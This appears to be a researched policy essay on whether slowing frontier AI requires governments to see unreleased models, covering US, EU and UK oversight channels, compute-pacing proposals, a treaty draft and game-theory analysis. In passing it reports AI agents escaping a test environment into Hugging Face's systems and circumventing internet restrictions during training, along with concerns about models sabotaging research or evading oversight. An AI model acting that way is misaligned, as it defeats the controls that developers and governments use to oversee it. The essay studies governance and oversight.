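# Does slowing frontier AI depend on governments seeing unreleased capabilities?

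## What governments can and cannot see of unreleased AI systems

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. A coordinated slowdown would bind several companies or states to do this work more slowly, either by agreement or because governments required it. Many people who want to keep that option open argue that governments first need visibility, meaning reliable and timely knowledge of what a developer has built, is building and is using internally. They say a state must know that a capability exists before it can negotiate over it, check a rival's promise about it or halt it in an emergency. Critics reply that some limits require little such knowledge, and that governments use what they learn mainly to compete, to buy and to decide who gets access. How much this disagreement matters in practice depends partly on how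 much governments already see.

### From training to release

A developer trains a model by running enormous amounts of text and other data through thousands of chips, often for months, until the model predicts that data well. Further training, on worked examples and by reinforcement learning (rewarding outputs that succeed at a task), makes the model able to follow instructions, write software or carry out long tasks as an agent. Staff then test it, and some start using it in their own work. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines this step, internal deployment, as making a system available exclusively to the organization that developed it. The developer may later release the model to customers.

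A company's own staff always have its newest model first. Stix and colleagues, most of them at the evaluation group Apollo Research, expected the gap between internal and public models to widen. The most valuable use of a very capable model may be AI research, because researchers are the scarcest labor a developer employs. A company whose models speed up its research gets its next model sooner, and that model speeds up the research again. Holding a system back also keeps competitors from learning how far ahead the company is. They thought some systems might never be used outside the company.

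The version that staff use can also differ substantially from the eventual product. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes "helpful-only" models, which developers train to comply with any request and keep for research. Internal systems may also have permissions that customers don't, such as reading the company's private code, launching training runs or directing other AI systems. An outsider who tests the released product therefore sees only part of what the company has.

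Once a model is on sale, outsiders can learn about it from customer complaints, academic research, news coverage and rivals' comparisons with their own products. A model used only inside the company has no customers to complain about it and no release notes. Kwon and Casper conclude that regulators cannot independently determine which internal systems exist, what those systems can do or how staff use them. They contrast this with nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site, and with drug trials, where companies file their protocols before testing starts.

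Their claim that internal deployment generates no outside signals is a little too strong, since much of their own evidence comes from public remarks by executives. Anthropic's Dario Amodei reported that AI wrote about 90% of the company's internal code, and OpenAI's Sam Altman announced a goal of a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. But executives choose what to mention and when, so a government that relied on such remarks would know only about the capabilities that companies wanted it to know about.

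### What reaches the American authorities

As of early December 2026, four arrangements give US authorities some knowledge of models that the public cannot yet use. Only California's is compulsory. (A 2023 federal rule made developers report on large training runs, but it is no longer in force.)

| Channel | What the developer discloses | When | To whom | Compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI testing | Access to a model, often with weakened safeguards | Before and after release, by agreement | Commerce Department, with testers from other agencies | No |
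| Executive order of June 2026 | Access to models with advanced hacking ability | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Federal government, with the National Security Agency setting the threshold | No |
| California's SB 53 | Summaries of risk assessments on internal use; reports of serious incidents | Summaries every three months or on another reasonable schedule; incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in danger | State Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour reports, any appropriate authority | Yes |
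| White House accord of September 2026 | Internal controls and safety practices | Outside auditors due by December 31, 2026 | Auditors and the company's own board | No |

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests frontier models under agreements it negotiates with each developer. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (May 5, 2026) announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of state-of-the-art models that remained unreleased. Developers frequently supply a version with its safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can measure the model's full capabilities. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings.

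This testing is probably the federal government's best view of unreleased models, and it is voluntary. No law requires a developer to sign an agreement or submit every model it has. The center had been renamed by November 2026, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes its focus as "demonstrable risks", with cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general, and most documents still use the center's older initials.) The examples don't include skill at AI research, the capability that most directly affects how soon the next model arrives. Evaluations also measure what a model can do, but don't show how many copies the company is running or what they are working on.

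President Trump opened a second route, through the security agencies, with Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). He gave a group of agencies 60 days to build a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with two main parts. A developer can ask whether a model still under development meets the NSA's threshold, and can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it "to other trusted partners".

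Press accounts sometimes shorten this to 30 days before public release, as O'Brien (2026) did for the Associated Press in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*. Under the order's wording, the government gets access earlier, before even a limited release to selected partners. The same section rules out any reading that would authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models.

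Officials finished the framework in early August. It was voluntary and dealt with hacking, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*. Five weeks later the White House had still not published it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so outsiders cannot tell exactly what companies have agreed to hand over. Voluntary review also may not reach every company. *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) reported that in late June the White House was still urging Meta to submit its models after OpenAI, Google and others had done so. The administration imposed binding restrictions on two Anthropic models that month, but Anthropic had unveiled both days earlier, according to O'Brien.

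California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, is the only one of the four laws that explicitly covers internal use (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Its main duties fall on "large frontier developers", companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. Each must publish a framework explaining, among other things, how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident such as an autonomous cyberattack or a model's escape from control.

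The company must then send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the company specifies. The public does not see these summaries. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, late amendments removed internal-use assessments from the bill's public disclosure requirements and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Companies do have to publish transparency reports when they deploy a model, which in this law means making it available to a third party.

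Kwon and Casper find several gaps in the law. The framework has to cover the decision to use a model "extensively internally", but the law does not define "extensively". The company also sets its own criteria for when changes to a model are large enough to disclose. They imagine a system that the company assesses in January and then fine-tunes and connects to new tools every day through February. By March it may be far more capable, even though no single change was large enough to report. The state eventually receives a quarterly summary, but it contains no underlying test data and the state has no technical means of checking it.

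The law provides two indirect checks. A materially false statement about catastrophic risk can bring a civil penalty, unless the company made it reasonably and in good faith, and safety staff are protected if they report dangers to the state attorney general or a federal authority. Both checks depend on someone inside the company noticing a problem and being willing to act on it.

It is also unclear how much of this would reach the federal government. California officials may forward incident reports and employees' reports, but the clause that allows this does not mention the summaries on internal use. Another clause restricts those summaries to personnel with a specific need to know.

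*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, defends the general approach. Because companies hold most of the expertise, the state trusts them to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, while it builds up its ability to verify their claims. The report concedes that the work on verification is unfinished, since California still has to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. New York's requires large developers to register with the state, so officials will know which companies to watch, though not necessarily which models those companies run.

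The newest arrangement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 29, 2026, signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The companies promised four layers of oversight, including internal controls, audits and scrutiny by their boards. These promises currently have no legal force, though Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the administration was considering making them binding. On December 3 the companies and the government's AI task force set deadlines for four goals of the accord, which Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) describes as nonbinding. The companies are to hire external safety auditors by December 31, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, adds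 January dates for control standards and board reviews. An auditor with good access could learn a great deal about internal models, but the companies hire the auditors, and the accord gives the government no legal right to their findings.

All four channels are weakest for models that were never meant for release. Suppose a large developer trains a model purely to speed up its own research. The executive order's 30-day window is counted back from a planned release, so it would not apply to this model. The company could still ask the NSA for a ruling, but it has little reason to. CAISI can test the model if the company offers it, and the auditors may come across it, depending on what the company hired them to examine. California should get the company's own summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from using the model. Stronger powers to demand documents would not fully solve this,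 because officials would still have to know which system to ask about. Kwon and Casper call the problem circular because oversight requires information that companies can be compelled to provide only through oversight.

### Britain and the European Union

Like CAISI, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models for the British government, gets access by agreement with developers. Ministers set it up in 2023 without any legal power to demand a model. The EU has binding law, and on Kwon and Casper's reading its AI Act covers internal use. The Act applies when a company puts a system into service "for own use", and the exemption for scientific research should not cover a developer that uses AI to speed up its commercial work. But that reading concerns systems used inside the EU, so a model used only by staff in California may fall outside it. Under the code of practice that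 accompanies the Act, a developer owes regulators a detailed report on a model's capabilities when it places the model on the market. For a purely internal model, regulators mainly get a high-level description of the company's safety processes and notice of any serious incident. One recital in the Act treats a model as being on the market once the developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service, so a developer that does this internally would arguably owe the detailed report too. Kwon and Casper do not draw that conclusion, and in January 2026 they described key boundaries of the Act's scope as untested.

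## What it means to call visibility a prerequisite, and which limits need little of it

Governments learn least about the models that companies keep for their own use. Whether this stands in the way of a slowdown depends on an argument that supporters of visibility rarely write out in full. It has four steps:

1. To slow frontier AI development, governments must negotiate limits with each other, verify that everyone keeps them, or compel companies to obey them.
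2. Each of these requires knowledge of what AI systems can do, including systems that developers have not released.
3. Governments mostly lack this knowledge.
4. Governments that want to be able to restrain AI must therefore gain visibility first, and gaining it early makes restraint possible.

Few people dispute that governments lack knowledge of advanced AI. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a think tank, reported that expertise in advanced AI is concentrated in a handful of companies and that the government is trying to catch up. It expected voluntary information-sharing to be insufficient as companies come to have more to lose from transparency.

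It is less clear that governments have to do the slowing. In September 2026, state legislators called on developers to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately (New York State Assembly, 2026). Third parties would verify it, and nobody would wait for the government, which the legislators expected to move more slowly than AI. But the companies have reasons to want government involved. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described an industry that increasingly expects to need a slowdown, but in which no developer can risk slowing down alone. Experts told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that developers want neutral, government-backed guidance that holds every company to the same rules. An agreement among companies would also need an outsider who could see inside each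 of them, so it would mainly change who inspects them.

Most of the disagreement is about whether any of this requires knowledge of capabilities, partly because "requires" can mean different things:

- On a strict reading, no slowdown is possible unless governments know what unreleased models can do.
- On a practical reading, governments can slow AI without this knowledge, but having it lets them aim better and give up less.
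- On a sufficiency reading, governments that see dangerous capabilities coming will act to restrain them.

### What supporters of visibility have claimed

CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, calls transparency into frontier AI "a prerequisite for the government and civil society to respond appropriately". OpenAI's blueprint for federal law, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026), states that "effective governance requires visibility" into how capabilities are evolving. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues argued in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) that policymakers cannot determine appropriate objectives for regulation without meaningful visibility.

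Each of these three statements has a qualifier that makes it weaker than the strict reading it resembles: respond *appropriately*, *effective* governance, *appropriate* objectives. A government that sees nothing can still act, but it can't tell whether its action fits the danger. None of the three sources was mainly about slowdowns. CSET was proposing light-touch measures for the near term, and its list of what policymakers need to understand includes what the models can do, how companies want them to behave, and how closely their behavior matches that.

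The best-known appeal for a slowdown option, "Pacing the Frontier", barely mentions visibility. On July 28, 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier developers published the statement, which is only a few sentences long and appears in full in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, that society "may need the option to buy time", and that competition pressures every company and country not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the statement, and both companies endorsed it. A week later it had more than 1,300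 signatories, according to the Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026).

The signatories want to start early because tools take time to build. This is a good reason, but it applies as much to chip monitoring or draft treaties as to tests of unreleased models. One signatory, Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, did argue for visibility first. In a comment that Mowshowitz reprinted, he wanted to begin with transparency about training, internal deployment and the pace of progress, because democratic decisions "are impossible" when the public and policymakers lack information. This comes close to the strict reading, but it covers only democratic decisions, and a government could impose a limit that its voters had no means of judging.

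Wolfe went on to write that transparency alone won't solve an international race. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that wants to halt work on superintelligence, asked more bluntly how the oversight mentioned in the statement would solve the problem. OpenAI's blueprint illustrates his point. It would eventually require CAISI to test the most capable models before public release, and would add regular outside assessments of internal deployments and of progress toward AI that improves itself. But CAISI could only recommend safeguards, and the developer would still decide whether to release, so officials would know much more than they do now but have no new power to stop anything.

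### Inputs, activities, capabilities and risk

So far "visibility" has covered several kinds of knowledge, and a limit may need one kind without the others.

| What a government sees | Examples | What this leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Chips, data centers, electricity use | What the chips are doing |
| Activities | Training runs; how a company divides its compute; AI agents doing research | What the resulting models can do |
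| Capabilities | Skill at hacking, biology or AI research | Whether safeguards hold, and how people or the model will use the skill |
| Risk | The chance of a catastrophe, given a model's capabilities, safeguards and uses | Whether the estimate is right |

Inputs are usually easier to check than capabilities or estimates of risk, since an inspector can count chips. Estimates of risk are the hardest to check, because they rest on judgments about events that have never happened. Capabilities are in between. A test can show that a model is able to do something, but a failed test may only mean that the testers prompted it poorly or that the model held back.

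A limit on activities may spare officials from measuring capabilities but still require information that companies guard more closely than information about capabilities. In the reporting system that Kolt and colleagues designed, developers would tell governments, other developers and independent experts about dangerous capabilities and safety incidents. They would tell only governments about current and upcoming training runs, because details of how a company trains its models are commercially sensitive.

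### Limits on how companies use compute

The AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed AI forecasts, published four proposals about a week after "Pacing the Frontier". Its *How to pace the US frontier* says the US government could already make American companies slow down with "essentially no further preparation". If this is right, the strict reading is false, at least within one country.

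Their simplest proposal is a pause. Companies would have to spend all their compute on external inference, which means running existing models for paying customers. A company that complied would have no compute left for training, and any chips its customers didn't need would sit idle. An official could enforce this without knowing what any model can do. Two kinds of progress would continue: staff could still find ways to run models more efficiently, and a company might generate a large stock of training data in advance for use when the pause ended.

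A pause is expensive, and the group treats it as a stopgap. A longer-lasting version would require companies to use at least 70% of their compute for external inference and at least 25% for safety research, leaving up to 5% for improving capabilities. The group assumes that insights from the safety research would improve capabilities about as much as another 5% of compute would, so the overall effect would resemble requiring only that at least 90% go to inference.

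The weakness of the safety minimum is that most research is partly about safety and partly about capabilities, and the company knows far better than any official which is which. The proposal mostly avoids the need for officials to decide by requiring companies to publish the code and results of whatever they do with the 25%. A company that used it to improve its models would fund the work alone and share the benefits with every competitor. Publication could also make the research worse, since a company might keep its best code and methods out of experiments it had to publish. The group would therefore start with a minimum of around 5%, low enough that little would be lost if companies spent all of it on capabilities, and raise it once the rules worked.

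The inference minimum needs protection too, because a company could rent its model to an outside firm, have that firm use it to produce training data, and buy the data back. So companies would have to promise not to buy AI-generated data or train on what their customers do, and someone must check that they keep these promises. The AI Futures Project thinks protected whistleblowers and harsh penalties might be enough, but would prefer auditors with the access of a privileged employee.

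A third proposal would let companies use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. A new model could not help build its successor during that time, which would weaken the feedback loop that makes internal models valuable to their developers. The rule would also delay the point at which a model capable of sabotaging AI research is involved in it. The public would probably get each model before the company's own researchers could use it, the reverse of the current order. If AI turns out to contribute little to research, the rule would barely affect companies, so the group hopes that skeptics of AI's contribution might accept it.

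Enforcement here depends on dates and on activity. Auditors would have to look at what a model was doing and decide whether it counted as AI research. They would probably also need a rule about updates. Kwon and Casper describe a model that a company fine-tunes every day, which is a problem for California's disclosure law. It would be a problem here too, because a model could be nine months old on paper and much more capable than it was nine months ago. Deciding which updates reset a model's age would bring back capability testing, unless the rule strictly banned updates.

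All three proposals therefore require little knowledge of capabilities, but they still depend on visibility, because someone has to see what a company's chips and models are doing, including models it has never released. That could be an independent auditor who tells the government only whether the company has complied. This is much less demanding than requiring officials to understand the frontier, but no current American arrangement provides it, since no law gives outside auditors that kind of access.

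### Limits on the size of training runs

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute applied the same idea worldwide in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which drafts a treaty to be led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10^24 computing operations, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. California's duties for large developers begin at 10^26 operations, a hundred times the threshold for the proposed ban.

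The draft relies on monitoring inputs and activities. Frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialized chips, so member states would locate existing chips, track new ones as factories produce them, and put every large group under monitoring. A group counts as large if it has more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors with physical access would then determine whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones.

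Scher and colleagues deliberately chose a limit that doesn't require anyone to measure what a model can do. They wrote that nobody knows what scale of training produces dangerous capabilities, so they set the threshold low, and they accept that it would catch ordinary models. Training DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which anyone can download, took about four and five times the permitted amount of computation. People could keep using such models, but nobody could train another on that scale.

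This is probably the best evidence for the practical reading. The drafters don't need to know what capabilities exist because their limit is broad enough to cover what they don't know, but it also covers much harmless work. Better knowledge might let a government exempt more of that work. A country that doubts the danger is also less likely to accept limits on harmless work, and Scher and colleagues concede that neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough in 2025 to accept them.

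A fixed compute threshold also permits more capable models over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed to reach a given capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a capability that needs 10^24 operations now would need about 1.2 × 10^22 after four years, and a few months later it would fall below the level at which monitoring begins. Progress can also be sudden. On the same estimates, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

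For this reason the draft also bans research that would make general AI models more capable, so enforcing it would mean monitoring researchers' work as well as counting chips. Enforcement would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work, and would be easier because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Inspectors would also check that developers used approved methods in permitted runs, since a new method would suggest that somebody had done forbidden research.

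### OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026

OpenAI has twice shown that a developer can stop training at short notice. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026), OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it carried out smaller ones to gather evidence about the model's behavior.

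Two developments had led to this. OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. One was a research prototype that, according to Nolan, OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI also had preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach "Critical", the highest level of hacking ability in its own safety policy. On August 7 it decided this was a real possibility and required monitoring whenever Astra used tools.

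OpenAI's September pause was broader. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reported that an AI agent in a training run got around the company's internet restrictions on September 20. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed the fix and tested its defenses further.

Knowledge of capabilities mattered a great deal in August, when OpenAI was reacting partly to its own tests of an unreleased model. It mattered less in September, when the company stopped because its assumption that the model could not reach the live internet had turned out to be false. That decision required no new measurement of the model's abilities. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, drew on this experience to propose a general rule that developers must produce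 structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Under such a rule, the developer must show that its precautions work, and a broken precaution is reason enough to stop.

Both pauses are weak evidence against the strict reading. OpenAI chose to stop based on what its own staff knew, and the pauses bound no other company. Outsiders also had to take its word for most of what it had stopped. In August, for instance, some training of Astra continued where it met the new security requirements, and only insiders could tell how much. A competitor deciding whether to pause too, or a government deciding whether to require a pause, would want better evidence than a company's announcement.

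### What remains unknown under a blunt limit

A government can write a rule about compute or the age of models without knowing much about capabilities, but it still has to decide when the rule should begin. The AI Futures Project is confident that aggressive pacing should start around the "Automated Coder" milestone, when a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than give up AI. Its members' median estimates for this range from 2027 to 2030, and they disagree about how much good it would do to start now. Waiting for the milestone is risky because a company may be well past it by the time everyone agrees that the company has reached it. The first sign would almost certainly appear inside a developer, in an unreleased model.

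Scher and colleagues avoid this problem by starting the halt at once. They think the field cannot reliably predict when dangerous capabilities will appear, so a government that waits for a warning may get it too late. This is reasonable for people who already think the risk is very high, but anyone less sure would have to accept all the drawbacks of a halt because of a danger that nobody has measured.

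Deciding how tight to make the limit is a similar problem. A constant percentage slows progress most while models are still fairly weak, but AI Futures Project would rather save the extra time for later, when the danger is greater and more capable AI could help with safety research. The group recommends measuring capabilities, including those of internal models, and adjusting the percentages accordingly. Measurement could begin after the limit was in force and gradually improve it, which fits the practical reading better than the strict one. Adjusting the limit this way would give companies a motive to make their models look weaker than they are, though the group expects auditors to be able to detect this.

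Their fourth and most ambitious proposal caps risk directly, at perhaps 1% per company per month. They start from a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover if companies go at full speed, and they think the cap could reduce this to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. Spread over three companies and 18 months, a 40% total comes to a little under 1% per company per month. But 18 months is their estimate for development at full speed. If the slowdown stretched this to 30 months, the same total would allow only about 0.6%. The numbers are illustrative, and the group calls a 1% limit enormously high by the standards of aviation. Even so, a government would have to know a great deal to apply such a cap, since assessors would need to forecast how models that don't yet exist, and the companies building them, would behave.

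OpenAI's most recent proposal requires nearly as much knowledge. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time they reached a new capability threshold. To judge when a model had reached one, they would use perplexity, a measure of how well it predicts text, alongside other tests. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (ai-today.org, 2026) notes that the company has specified neither the first threshold nor the evidence needed to pass it. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, read the proposal as a way of saying that there are no limits. That is harsh, but a threshold without a number doesn't yet bind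 anybody, and choosing the number will require knowing what models on either side of it can do.

Ending a limit may take more knowledge than starting one. The conditions Scher and colleagues suggest for lifting their ban include a years-long record of solving alignment problems (making AI systems reliably act as people intend) and an established consensus that the methods would work on superintelligence. Counting chips could not show that either condition had been met. OpenAI's September pause had a clearer end point because its cause was a specific gap in the network controls that engineers could find, fix and test. The company gave no comparable test for resuming its largest run in August, saying only that it wanted more evidence of alignment.

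A domestic limit may also have to end because of events abroad. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at roughly four to eight months. It estimates that if American companies halted, Chinese companies would need about a year to catch up, because they now learn a great deal from American models and methods. In 2025, Scher and colleagues expected a pause by the United States alone to gain only around six months. The AI Futures Project answers fears of losing the lead by saying that the United States could speed up again if China were about to overtake it. Officials could lift the limit in time only if they knew what Chinese companies had built but not released, even if the limit itself required little knowledge of American models.

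Progress may also continue by routes that the limit doesn't cover, such as better algorithms, more efficient inference, or a new approach to AI that needs far fewer chips. The hardest case is one in which a company already has a model that can do most AI research by itself. Under a ban on large training runs, the company could still use that model to look for cheaper ways to train the next one, so governments would have to control how companies run models as well as how they train them. Scher and colleagues wanted to avoid this because it would require much more intrusive measures, and they designed their treaty on the assumption that it would take effect before anyone had trained a dangerous system.

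It's uncertain whether that assumption still holds. AI already writes most of Anthropic's code, and in June 2026 OpenAI saw early signs that AI was speeding up its own development. Neither fact proves that a company has a system that can do research on its own. But a government choosing between a limit on training and a limit that also covers existing models would need to know whether any company has such a system, and it couldn't find out by counting chips or measuring training runs.

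## Negotiating limits on capabilities

A government may be able to slow its own companies without measuring any models, but it needs a rival's consent for a limit that binds both countries. The two could negotiate limits on chips or training runs. OpenAI's November proposal for capability thresholds would instead have them negotiate limits on what AI systems can do, and the case for letting governments see unreleased capabilities looks much stronger for limits of that kind.

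### What a negotiator has to know

A proposed treaty might ban any model that can do most AI research without human help. An American negotiator would need some reason to think such a model is dangerous, since otherwise there would be nothing to negotiate. The negotiator would also need to know how close American developers are to the limit. If their best internal models are two years away from it, the United States would give up little for now by signing, but if one company already has a model past the limit, the country would be promising to give up an existing model. A negotiator who didn't know about that model could put the country in breach on the day it signed.

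The size of the American lead over China also matters, because it affects which country gives up more. The value of what the banned models would have done for medicine, business or the armed forces matters too. Companies can answer the question about the line better than anyone else, but they know less about the lead because they can't see inside Chinese companies either.

### How belief in a shared danger changes the choice

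A simple game theory model shows why belief in the danger matters. The United States and China each choose whether to race or restrain themselves. Each pair of numbers below gives the American payoff first and the Chinese payoff second. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

| United States | China | Neither expects a shared danger | Both expect a shared loss of 2 if anyone races |
|---|---|---|---|
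| Restrains | Restrains | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Races | Restrains | 4, 1 | 2, −1 |
| Restrains | Races | 1, 4 | −1, 2 |
| Races | Races | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |

Without a shared danger, each country does better by racing, whether or not its rival does. Its payoff is 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if the rival races. So both race and get 2, although both would prefer the 3 they would get by both holding back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise to hold back gives little assurance because each side gains by breaking it.

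The last column subtracts 2 from both countries whenever either one races, since a catastrophe caused by one country's AI would hurt the other as well. If its rival shows restraint, a country now gets 3 for restraint and only 2 for racing. If its rival races, racing is still better, because the danger exists either way and a country that showed restraint would also lose the race. Game theorists call this an assurance game, in which each side prefers restraint as long as it is confident enough that the other will show restraint too.

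The larger the shared loss from a race, the less confident a country needs to be that its rival will show restraint. If the shared loss is *D* and the chance that the rival shows restraint is *p*, the expected value of restraint is 3*p* + (1 − *D*)(1 − *p*), and the expected value of racing is (4 − *D*)*p* + (2 − *D*)(1 − *p*). The difference is *pD* − 1, so restraint is better when *p* is greater than 1/*D*. With a loss of 2, the country must think its rival is more likely than not to show restraint. With a loss of 10, any chance above 10% is enough. With a loss of 1 or less, restraint is never the better choice, even if the rival is certain to show it.

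*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion without a formal model. Finke argues that states that strongly believe in a large-scale risk should care less about how easily they can verify an agreement and how much sovereignty they lose, and uses this to explain why states accepted nuclear inspections. The paper assumes that governments negotiating over AI would fear it about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s. Finke supports this partly with a statement signed by leading AI figures in both countries, but these are scientists and executives, and the people who negotiate treaties may not share their fears.

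A government can also know that a model is powerful without believing that it endangers its owner. A briefing on a model's hacking skill might mainly make winning the race look more valuable. If the payoff for racing alone, before subtracting the shared loss from the danger, rose from 4 to 6, that loss would have to exceed 3 instead of 1 before either country would want to hold back when the other did.

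### When only one side has the evidence

Suppose American officials have tested an unreleased model and expect the shared loss of 2, while Chinese officials have seen nothing and expect no loss. China races, because racing is its best choice whatever the United States does. American officials can predict this, and their best reply is to race too, which gives the United States a payoff of 0 instead of −1. Both countries race even though one government knows that mutual restraint would be better for both.

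The American government would therefore have to convince the Chinese government that the danger is real. This is hard for a country that is ahead, because it would want its rival to stop either way, so Chinese officials would have good reason to distrust a warning that came with a request to stop. They might believe test results that their own experts could repeat. But repeating the tests could require access to the model, or detailed instructions for bringing out the dangerous behavior, and either might help China build a similar system.

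Sharing test methods is easier than sharing models. Each government could run the same test on its own country's systems and learn about the danger without trusting the other. This only works if both governments can access their own developers' unreleased models, so access by the US government alone would not be enough.

### Why the size of the American lead matters

Finke puts the American lead at about seven months, within the AI Futures Project's range of four to eight. The project estimates that China would need longer than that, about a year, to catch up after an American halt, because Chinese companies would have no new American models to learn from.

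American officials can use the estimate to judge roughly how long their companies could stop before China drew level. It also sets an upper limit on how long they could safely overlook Chinese cheating. Chinese officials can use it to judge how large a disadvantage an agreement could lock in. If each country froze at its current level, the United States would keep its advantage for as long as the freeze lasted, so China would have little reason to sign.

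A common ceiling would divide the burden differently. If negotiators set it at the level of today's best American model, American companies would have to stop at once, while Chinese companies could continue for about a year until they reached it. The United States would lose its whole lead, even though the same rule applied to both countries. A ceiling well above both countries' current models would be easier to accept because neither would have to give anything up at first, but it wouldn't slow anyone down until one of them reached it.

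Both governments may be relying on an estimate of the American lead that leaves out the most important models, since outsiders can compare only the models they can test. If an American developer had an internal model six months ahead of its products, and no Chinese developer had an equivalent, the real lead would be about 13 months instead of seven. A capability limit that looked safely above the best American models might then be below the internal one.

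Finke expects a leading state with a larger gap to care more about whether the conditions for relaxing an agreement track the real risk, and less about whether they are easy to verify. This assumes that the leader mainly wants to reduce risk. A leader that mainly wants to win might see the size of the gap as a reason not to negotiate.

### Signing before the facts are in

States have signed agreements while knowing much less than this. Governments adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer in March 1985, two months before British scientists published their discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole. The convention contained no binding cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals. Governments agreed to those in the Montreal Protocol in 1987, when they knew about the hole but scientists were still arguing over its cause.

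Not knowing who would win a race can even make a treaty easier to reach. Suppose the 2 that each country expects from a race is an average of 4 for the winner and 0 for the loser. A country with no idea who would win should accept an enforceable treaty worth 3, even if it expects no shared danger. If it then learned that it was going to win, it would refuse the 3 because it could get 4 by racing, unless it expected the danger to lower its payoff from racing by more than 1. The rival would want the treaty more than before, but both countries would have to sign it.

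This is a good objection to the idea that more visibility always helps negotiations, but it applies to knowledge of the lead, not knowledge of the danger. However, officials will often learn about both from the same briefing, because a test that shows an American model doing something alarming also shows that an American company got there first.

Finke's July 2026 paper suggests how governments could sign a treaty before they know what would make AI safe. Finke imagines the NATO countries and China agreeing to cap the computing power used to train a model, with little to enforce the cap except each country's reputation. Finke also looked at how earlier treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships and the environment end. None lists conditions under which the treaty lapses because it has achieved its purpose. They mostly set out what happens when a dissatisfied member wants to leave.

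Writing such conditions for AI would be difficult because the signatories would have to agree on the reasons for the limit as well as the limit itself. One government might fear losing control of AI, another engineered pandemics, and a third mass unemployment. Evidence that would reassure the first might be irrelevant to the others. Companies with money at stake would also try to satisfy the conditions on paper, regardless of the real risk.

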